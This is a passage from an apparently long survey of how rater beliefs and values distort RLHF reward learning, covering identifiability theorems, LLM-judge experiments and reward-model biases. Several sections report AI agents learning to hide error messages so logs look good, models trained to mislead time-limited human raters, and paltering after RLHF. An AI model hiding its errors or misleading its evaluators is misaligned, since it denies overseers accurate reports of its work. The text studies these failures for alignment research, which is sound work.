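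*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares two systems of this kind and finds that only the earlier one, by Karni and Schmeidler, guarantees a unique subjective probability. The other, by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, doesn't because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability.

Asking a rater to imagine that the drug's chance is 0.5 poses the same type of question as these lotteries. The drawback is that the answers are hypothetical. Nobody can choose whether to be ill, so no record of actual choices, however long, contains the second ranking.

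### Raters who may not choose what they want

So far we have assumed that raters tend to choose what they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, including false beliefs. The observer sees only the behaviour.

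Their first theorem states that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because one can choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. The same behaviour could come from a person who wants nothing, one who wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, or one who wants the opposite and always takes the worst action by their own standards.

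Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair of planner and reward lets us compute the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. We can build the contrived pairs from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so they are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account of someone's biases and goals is probably longer. Reversing the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given barely lengthens the description, so a sensible account and its reversed version are about equally simple.

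An AI system that acts on the wrong pair could do very badly, because whichever reward function it maximises, the observer can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one. The simplicity argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. But the basic theorem doesn't depend on the choice of language. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

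The theorem also limits what we can learn about raters by giving them information. Imagine a perverse rater who shares the first rater's beliefs but values relief at −3 and harm at +2, and who tends to pick whichever answer she values less. She chooses answer A 88% of the time, but only 27% of the time after hearing that the chance of relief is 0.2. Her labels match the first rater's in every condition, even though she wants the user to come to harm.

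An assumption about how people choose rules her out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one that observation can't supply. The Bradley-Terry formula includes a mild one, that raters choose the option they value more at least half the time. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share assumptions of this kind. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, labels determine the difference between the rater's scores for two answers, but not how much of a score comes from belief.

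### Raters who see only part of what happened

If developers knew exactly what a rater believed, they could work out some or all of the rater's values from the labels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its main example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log, from which the agent can hide error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

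When raters see everything, their labels determine the total reward of each course of events, up to an added constant. When they see only a log, they score the average reward of what might have happened, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for this difference, so it trains the agent to produce logs that look good. If raters aren't suspicious enough of a silent log, the agent learns to hide its errors.

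Lang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, which they call *overjustification*: the agent gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. They prove that whenever the best policy by the learned reward isn't truly a best policy, and the reverse also holds, the agent trained this way must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.)

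Now suppose the developers know the rater's beliefs. Let B be a table with one row for each possible log, listing the probability that the rater gives to each course of events after reading it. Let G be the list of total rewards for the courses of events. The rater's scores for the logs are then B·G. A change to G has no effect on the labels if its average under the rater's beliefs is zero for every log. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the *kernel* of B, or ker B. Some of these changes are impossible, because the total reward has to come from adding up a reward for each state along the way. If Γ is the operation that adds these rewards up, the possible changes form its *image*, im Γ. The labels determine G up to a constant if and only if

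ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

In other words, no change to the rewards, apart from adding a constant to all the totals, can leave every label as it was.

The first software example fails this condition. A log that reports success looks the same whether or not the agent had turned off error messages. Suppose a rater who reads it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the agent installed the software normally and a 0.1 chance that it had messages turned off, and values these at 5 and 4. The log's score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, but values of 4 and 13 would give the same score. A reward model with the second pair of values would fit the labels perfectly and reward the agent for turning off error messages, even though the developers had the rater's beliefs exactly right. In the second example, with the long logs, the condition holds and the labels are sufficient.

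Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, two for each example. They computed the choices of a simulated rater, fitted rewards to them, and found the best policy for those rewards. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account chose the right action in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the labels did not determine the reward in that simulation, and the fourth simulation failed for the same reason. The rewards were short lists of numbers for a toy environment, so the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show how a neural reward model for text would behave.

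### Modelling what raters notice

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a table of beliefs about every possible course of events is unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses features instead. For instance, a rater judges a piece of code by how valid and simple it seems and whether it seems to contain errors or security holes. Each feature has a value to the rater, and the score is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. For simplicity, the theory assumes that raters report scores directly and not just choices.

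In one of their examples, a rater scores four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability, but she misses it and believes the code is valid. Because she never believes a vulnerability is present, her scores contain no information about how much she minds one. A reward model could treat vulnerabilities as good and still fit all four scores.

Then she scores a fifth piece of code, which is also valid and has a vulnerability that she notices. The difference between this score and the score for the code she misread is the value she places on a vulnerability. The misread code now helps the developers measure that value, if they know she misread it. If they assume she noticed both vulnerabilities, they have two pieces of code with the same features and different scores, and a least-squares fit would give a vulnerability half its true penalty.

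The general condition is that the features of every possible outcome must be combinations of feature profiles the rater has believed she was looking at. Her beliefs about particular items can be wrong, as long as they cover the whole range. In the drug example, a rater who never realises that any drug is dangerous can't teach a reward model how bad the danger is, however many answers she labels. But developers don't need every rater to be well informed about every answer, if they know what each rater knew.

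The difficult part is knowing what each labeler knew. Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large language model, but don't test the idea. A broader model leaves at least as much undetermined as the true one, so if developers make it broad enough to be confident that it covers the true model, the labels may no longer determine the values.

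### When the rater sees the outcome

Raters' beliefs affect their preferences less when they can see how things turned out. In robotics, raters often compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model of their choices adds up only the rewards within each clip, but people also like a clip for what they expect to happen after it. In chess, for example, they may prefer a clip that ends in a position they expect to win.

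The model in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* therefore scores a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the rewards within the clip plus V(s), the rater's estimate of all the reward that will follow from the final state s. The learner fits the rewards and V together, and V reflects the rater's expectations, even if they are wrong.

The paper proves that rewards fitted this way match the rater's goals under two assumptions. First, some reward function must represent the rater's preferences over endless futures. Second, the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after the first clip to the one she imagines after the second. This second assumption also requires her to imagine futures in which the clip has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs.

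A simulation tested the model with two raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and come back on the opposite side, so she thought that every corner was close to the goal. The two raters therefore made different choices, but the method recovered the same rewards from either set. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations counted for more in the raters' choices. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. Using such pairs is another way to hold beliefs fixed while values vary.

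A learner can misread preferences if it uses the wrong model of how raters judge clips. Suppose one clip earns 0 and ends where the rater expects +1 more, while another earns 0.5 and ends where she expects −1. She prefers the first because its total is 1 and the second's is −0.5. A learner that counts only the rewards within each clip concludes that the first action is better in itself, and if the data contain enough pairs like this one, it ranks the two actions wrongly. The bootstrapped model avoids this mistake by adding V, the value the rater expects after the clip ends. It also works for raters who count only what happens in the clip, since V can be zero everywhere. It fails for raters who judge each action by how far it falls short of the best available one, if they are wrong about how the world works, because their mistaken beliefs then affect the score at every step and V can't account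 for them.

This solution is of limited use for a chatbot. The rater reads answer A, but the relief or harm comes after the text ends, so nearly everything she cares about falls under V. Labels on finished outcomes would work better, for example if raters compared accounts of what happened to patients who followed the advice.

### What raters think the agent can do

Raters may also have beliefs about the agent they are helping to train. A rater might prefer a quick route along a cliff for a robot they believe is skilled, and a long detour for a clumsy one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied how much these beliefs matter. They assume that raters judge an action by what they expect the agent to do afterwards.

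They also derive a limit on how much a rater's mistaken beliefs can reduce the agent's reward. If the rater's estimate of how well things will go after an action differs by δ from the belief that would produce the best trained agent, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ again sets how much later steps count. With γ at 0.9 and an error of 1 point, the loss is at most 10 points. If the rater misjudges several actions, δ is the largest error. The theorem assumes that raters never choose at random and that training produces an agent that respects every label.

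One experiment, in a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, varied how often the agent moved at random and how often simulated raters thought it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from raters who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 from raters who thought it never did. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, labels from raters who knew this did worse, giving 1.5 compared with 3.1 from raters who thought it never did.

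They then ran an experiment with people recruited online, who watched 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, one saw it drift across lanes and crash, and one saw no video. After attention checks, 146 of the 259 participants remained, and the analysis used 46 from each group. It included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, averaged for each person.

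The three groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video. The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a random person from the crash group would prefer cautious driving more than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

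Dandekar and colleagues conclude that beliefs about an agent's abilities affect preferences. In written comments, the crash group described the car as less safe, which supports this conclusion. But a video of a crash may also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of this car, and that would produce the same labels. Stating the car's accident rate in numbers would be a cleaner test, though less vivid. The study also excluded over two-fifths of the participants and every answer given with less than extreme confidence, which is another reason to want a replication.

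### How much a wrong model of the rater matters

All these methods need a model of what raters believe or how they choose, and no such model will be exactly right. The same error about a rater's beliefs distorts the inferred values far more when the rater thinks the outcome is unlikely. Suppose the developers know how much each of the two raters minds harm, but guess a chance of relief that is 0.1 lower than the rater's own. They would infer that the first rater values relief at 3.7, when the true value is 3. For the second, who thinks relief is unlikely, they would infer 29 when the true value is 14.

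Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for demonstrations, where a learner infers the reward from someone's actions. They measured the error in the assumed model of the human by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Their first result applies when actions can vary continuously. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, yet the learner's squared error in that human's reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

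The proof uses a hypothetical human who behaves as the model predicts except under one extreme reward. The learner sees a single action from this human, a number between 0 and 1. The extreme reward makes actions in a tiny window around that number a billion times more likely. If the window is narrow enough, the human and the model almost never differ. But the observed action is strong evidence for the extreme reward, and the learner cannot detect this. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have a bias that matches the data so exactly.

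Their second result rules such cases out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Consider how the logarithm of the probability of an action changes as we vary the reward parameters. The condition requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

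(2/c) × the average KL divergence between the human and the assumed model

If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the expected squared error.

For false beliefs about how the world works, Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence by the size of the error in the beliefs, but the limit is loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ at 0.9, the limit is 800 times that error, so an error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 8. Their experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, with simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too little about the future, small divergences occurred alongside small reward errors. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real people playing the landing game. The error in the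 inferred reward shrank as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy.

Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for preference labels. If the labels would determine the rewards given the rater's true beliefs, then a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred total rewards that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be very large when the labels only just determine the rewards.

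Both results therefore require the labels to determine the values, which Hong and colleagues assume outright. Labels on answer A alone don't do this. Even if we know that the first rater believes the chance is 0.8, we could raise his value for relief by 1 and lower his value for harm by 4, and his score would still be 2.0. That change leaves the probability of his labels the same, so c is zero and the limit on the error is infinite. More labels of the same kind leave c at zero. Labels he gives after hearing that the chance is 0.2 raise c above zero, as long as his utilities stay within a fixed range. The same change in values would then lower his score by 3.

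## Measuring error that comes from missing knowledge

Researchers can estimate how much of an evaluator's error comes from missing knowledge by having it score the same answers with and without the relevant evidence in the prompt. If it weighs outcomes the same way both times, the difference in scores estimates the error that missing knowledge causes, given the evaluator's existing values.

In the drug example, the difference is 7.5 points if the evaluator takes in everything the leaflet contains. If the leaflet only lowers the evaluator's estimate of the chance of relief from 0.7 to 0.4, the score falls from 5.5 to 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1, so the experiment measures 4.5 points of missing knowledge. The remaining 7 points of error then look like a difference in values, although 3 of them come from the evaluator's failure to fully use the leaflet.

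The estimate of error from missing knowledge is too large if the evidence helps the evaluator in ways other than supplying facts. An expert's model answer, for example, contains facts but also shows which answer the researchers want, so an evaluator could do better just by checking whether a response's wording matches it.

### Judges with and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports this comparison on public datasets for question answering, summarisation, translation, instruction following and claim checking. All the evaluators were judges, not reward models with a numerical head. The blind judge saw the answer and sometimes the question. The informed judge also saw the material the answer had to be consistent with, such as a news article or retrieved passages.

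One answer about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house claimed that the retrieved passages gave no figure, though one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The blind judge could not have detected this mistake from the answer alone, and it found nothing wrong in three separate runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge pointed out the range.

The clearest figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims was supported. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

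The lowest-scoring informed judge therefore beat the highest-scoring blind judge by 0.188. The three blind judges differed by only 0.022, although the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Using a more capable model did not make up for the missing document. But three models are a small sample, and a blind judge would do better if it had learned the document's contents in pretraining.

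Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 43% of supported claims to 15%. On a set of news summaries, all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The blind judge caught 93% of the sentences with errors but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. When given the article, the judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the errors. An evaluator that lacks the facts can penalise good answers as well as approve bad ones.

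If missing knowledge explains these gains, they should be largest for errors that nobody could detect from the answer alone. Before scoring the results, the researchers sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them was. Showing the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by 21 points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the answer, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain was 0.65, or 0.58 without two sets of translations out of English, for which the source text made the judge worse.

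Giving the judge the source hardly helped with summaries of long documents, where balanced accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.700. The researchers suspect that the judge couldn't use a source that long. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator already knew the facts.

### Controls for what else the evidence does

The study also tested whether extra text with no relevant facts changes a judge's behaviour. On a set of answers to questions, the judge found 61% of marked errors without a source, 92% with the right source, and 76% with a source that belonged to a different question. Measured only by errors found, the irrelevant source gave about half the benefit of the right one. But the judge was just flagging more errors overall, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right source lowered them to 7.5.

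For questions with a single correct answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the underlying knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage arises because the judge can match a correct answer to it, so using the reference as the evidence would overstate how much knowledge the judge had lacked. For the news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary along with the article instead reduced balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. A good summary can include points that the reference leaves out, and the judge tended to treat these as errors.

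The estimated gain from the knowledge also depends on the choice of blind condition. Removing the question from the blind judge's prompt raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145, which cut the estimated gain from 0.21 to roughly 0.06. The question may have led the judge to guess an answer and mark down anything different, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

When judges write free-text complaints, someone has to decide whether a complaint identifies the marked error. On one dataset, giving judges the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% under lenient matching, but lowered it from 95% to 92% under a strict method based on quoted text. The strict method gave this result because it credited judges for quoting the faulty passage even if their complaint was about something else. LLM-AggreFact avoids this problem because the judge's verdicts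 can be compared directly with its labels.

The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, committed 83 testable predictions to a private repository before the runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold and 50 were right about the direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, but the contrast between blind and informed judges held up.

They also measured what happens when a system acts on a blind judge's complaints. Language models revised answers to instructions with checkable requirements, such as length limits, and a program calculated the share of requirements met. That share fell from 84% to 70% when the complaints came from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, but rose to 87% when the models were asked to revise without any complaints. With the blind judge's complaints, the revisions met 90 requirements that the original answers had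 missed and broke 331 that they had met. On question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source, its complaints did no more damage than asking for a revision without complaints.

### When the evidence has gaps

Evidence can also be incomplete, and an evaluator may trust it too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested judges on answers that cite internet standards. Newer standards sometimes replace older ones, so an answer may cite one that is no longer in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and newer standards, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replaced standards.

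Four judges each caught between 31 and 46 of 48 outdated citations from the texts alone, and 47 or 48 when given a correct record of which documents had been replaced. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. They also included 48 decoys, in which a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it. They counted a false alarm when a judge flagged a decoy as replaced.

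| Judge | Outdated citations caught, out of 24: texts only / with incomplete record / with record and warning | Decoys flagged, out of 48: same three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 1 / 22 | 6 / 0 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 9 / 23 | 8 / 0 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 / 17 | 9 / 4 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 0 / 5 | 6 / 0 / 1 |

Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than without it, although it read the same texts in both cases. This also happened when the researchers deleted a different random half of the documents, which shared 12 documents with the first, and when the record was worded to state only that it contained no replacement, which was true. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 of the 24 outdated citations and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

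A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but their false alarms on decoys rose again. Shah and colleagues think the judges went back to relying on the texts rather than learning to use the record better. They argue that a judge weighing both would have no reason to flag more decoys. This argument seems too strict, because a judge that can't tell which entries are wrong has a reason to rely less on all of them.

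For these 24 citations, subtracting the blind result from the informed one would give a negative estimate of Gemini's missing knowledge. The experiment measures missing knowledge only if the evidence is correct and complete on the point at issue. The reply format may also explain some of the judges' silence. When the researchers added a code for a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 citations, but the other judges rarely or never did.

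### Raters who are short of time

Human raters may have the evidence but no time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*: correctness (R\*), the judgment of a rater with limited time (R-human), and the automatic reward used in training (R-train), which imitates such a rater. They compared language models' answers before and after training on R-train.

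In the question-answering task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. People without time limits determined the correct answers, and a full set of tests determined whether the programs were correct. For programming, R-train rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests.

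| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues found that raters spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, and that most raters' error rates rose, so a few careless people don't explain the result. The raters earned more for correct decisions and were answering factual questions, so differing values probably don't explain their mistakes. But no group judged the same outputs with unlimited time, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes extra time would have prevented.

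In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code for the question-answering experiments and found that the reward models never saw the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The policy saw a version of the passage cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

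They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and co-authors defended the setup in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate raters who can't check a long text, and they described cutting off long inputs as common in training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice.

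The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't challenge the measurements of human error, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained models in only one of the three settings. Their comparison also gives evidence about missing knowledge in a reward model with a numerical output, a type of model that the experiments on judges didn't test. Most of the gain in accuracy came from supplying the text, but the policy and the reward model received it together, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the reward model.

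*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines decisions people made after talking to an assistant. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected truths) did similar harm, but after RLHF, paltering did more. This result is related to the earlier study because paltering works on people who lack the facts the assistant left out, but it isn't a replication.

### Mistakes that raters share

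Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but not of shared ones. Suppose well-informed raters would prefer answer B to answer A 90% of the time, but a random 20% of their labels are reversed. B then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between their scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. B still ranks first, and with enough labels a reward model will learn that ranking.

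Suppose that every rater overlooks the heart condition and so prefers answer A 90% of the time. A million labels will only make the reward model more certain that A is better. The model predicts labels best if it learns the raters' mistake and the kinds of answer on which they tend to make it. Having several raters label each answer doesn't help if none of them knows about the condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that an AI system would kill its human raters if it perfectly maximised their ratings, because raters make systematic errors and a good predictor of ratings will reproduce them. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, starts with a reader who accepts that the reward would be wrong in some places, but asks why a slightly wrong reward would be catastrophic and not just lose some value in those places.

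The other participant replies that a slightly wrong reward is safe if it is roughly right everywhere. He thinks human ratings are far off in many situations, and that strong optimisation will lead to those situations. The reader counters that a small flaw can be enough. When he tried to read as many pages a day as possible, he drifted towards light books, though these were neither strange nor extreme. The reader also suggests that a trillion varied examples might determine every aspect of a concept such as happiness that people care about.

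In reply to this last point, the other participant expects a capable model to form a concept of happiness much like ours even without labels, but expects training on ratings to make the model aim at the rating process instead. This is an argument about future systems, and the dialogue gives no measurements. A mistake that raters share does more damage the more often the policy meets, or learns to produce, the answers on which they make it. The reader also considers having people rate a fixed set of outcomes, so that no policy can adapt to the raters, but notices that a policy trained on the resulting reward model could exploit that model's errors instead.

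### Looking for conflicts between policy and reward model

Checking every answer against good evidence takes a lot of work. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) propose choosing which answers to check by looking for conflicts between the reward model and the policy before training. They argue that these conflicts often reveal *shared ignorance*, where neither model knows enough.

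Their first measure, the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS), applies to a single answer:

PACS = |(reward − average reward) / σ_r − (log-probability − average log-probability) / σ_π|

The log-probability measures how likely the policy is to write the answer. The averages and standard deviations (σ) come from several answers to the same prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below, its PACS is 2.

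The other measure, which they call the Kendall-Tau distance, compares how the two models rank all the answers to a prompt. It takes the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so if the models agree on 10 and disagree on 18, the result is −8/28, or about −0.29. Despite the name, a higher value means more agreement. The method selects prompts with a low value on this measure and a high average PACS, collects new labels on their answers, retrains the reward model, and then trains the policy.

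One experiment used a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, trained on mostly different categories of harmful content. Neither had seen examples about environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. GPT-4o or another reward model, rather than people, supplied the new labels. On a scale where lower means safer, ordinary training scored 3.92. With labels from the other reward model, labeling randomly chosen answers lowered the score to −0.64 at best, while labeling the same number of high-conflict answers lowered it to −2.90. With labels from GPT-4o, the corresponding scores were −1.46 and −3.53. Conflict-based selection also did better than random selection on helpfulness.

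Raising the PACS threshold from 1.4 to 1.6 selected fewer answers and gave safer policies, but random sets of matching size also gave safer policies as they shrank, improving from 2.27 to −0.64. The researchers credit the PACS result to better targeting, which can't explain the improvement with random sets.

High-conflict answers may be useful to label even when they don't reveal ignorance. If the policy has learned to answer medical questions directly and the reward model rewards caution, the two will conflict because they differ in values, even when both represent the risk correctly. The log-probability of a whole answer also falls as the answer gets longer, so a reward model that scores long answers higher can create a conflict through length alone. *Targeting Misalignment* acknowledges that shared ignorance is hard to distinguish from *complementary knowledge*, where the reward model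 usefully corrects the policy. It recommends treating all strong conflicts as candidates for review.

The policy and the reward model can also agree because both lack the same knowledge. If neither has information about the heart condition, the policy may readily write answer A and the reward model may score it highly, so the method would pass over it. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues treat agreement as low-risk because they assume the policy is strong, but a generally strong policy can still lack this fact.

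To help sort the conflicts the method finds by cause, researchers could put the relevant fact in both models' prompts and measure the conflict again. If it disappeared, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If it remained, the models might weigh the outcomes differently, or one of them might have failed to use the fact.

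## Measuring error that comes from differing values

To measure value error, researchers have to keep differences in belief out of the comparison. They can have an evaluator score answers to questions on which no fact is in dispute, then compare its scores with a chosen standard. They can also grade each answer on separate properties, such as accuracy or risk, and estimate how much each grade counts in the evaluator's overall preferences.

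In the drug example, if the question stated the true chances and the evaluator accepted them, only the 4-point value error would remain. Published tests are less direct. They use questions about what is great or terrible, or questions from opinion polls.

### One-word answers and inherited values

Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it started as, and training on preference labels doesn't always replace them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models with numerical heads, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They extended the earlier test of every one-token reply, which included the question about the greatest thing ever, to 54 prompts, half positive and half negative.

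They then compared the ranks of 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On negative prompts the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

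Both families favoured communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The difference already exists in the pretrained language models, before anyone trains them on preferences. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. The researchers weighted this by the average of the two probabilities, so that tokens neither model would ever write hardly count:

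½(p + q)(log q − log p)

If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability p of 0.1 and Llama gives it a probability q of 0.5, the result is 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48. For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, the highest measured value was 0.50, for "Freedom". "Love" had −0.39, the lowest value apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

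Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so the researchers also trained their own, using the same preference pairs and settings for a small Llama and a small Gemma. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to reduce the gap. Even with that many, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. A published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

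Labels can't explain a gap between two models that learned from the same labels. Most preference pairs probably have little bearing on whether freedom matters more than love, so training on them would do little to change the base model's leaning. But the study measures a difference between reward models, not an error, because it sets no standard for how much agency should count. A high score for "Love" may also partly reflect people's habit of giving that reply. And a leaning in one-word replies may have little to do with how a model weighs pain relief against injury in a full answer.

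### Agreement with survey respondents

Opinion surveys provide many standards to compare reward models with, one for each group surveyed. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models that output numerical scores with the answers of real people. One dataset contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, with answers from 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Elle used each model to score every answer choice, then converted the scores into percentages by taking exponentials, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does for two answers. Agreement with a group is 1 minus the distance between the model's percentages and the group's, as a share of the largest possible distance. With four ordered choices, the largest distance is three steps, so if the model's percentages are all one step away from the group's, agreement is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

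Overall agreement depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, PRISM, people from many backgrounds rate conversations with chatbots. Agreement with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the seven models ranked the groups in the Pew data similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was highest with people from the American South with less formal education.

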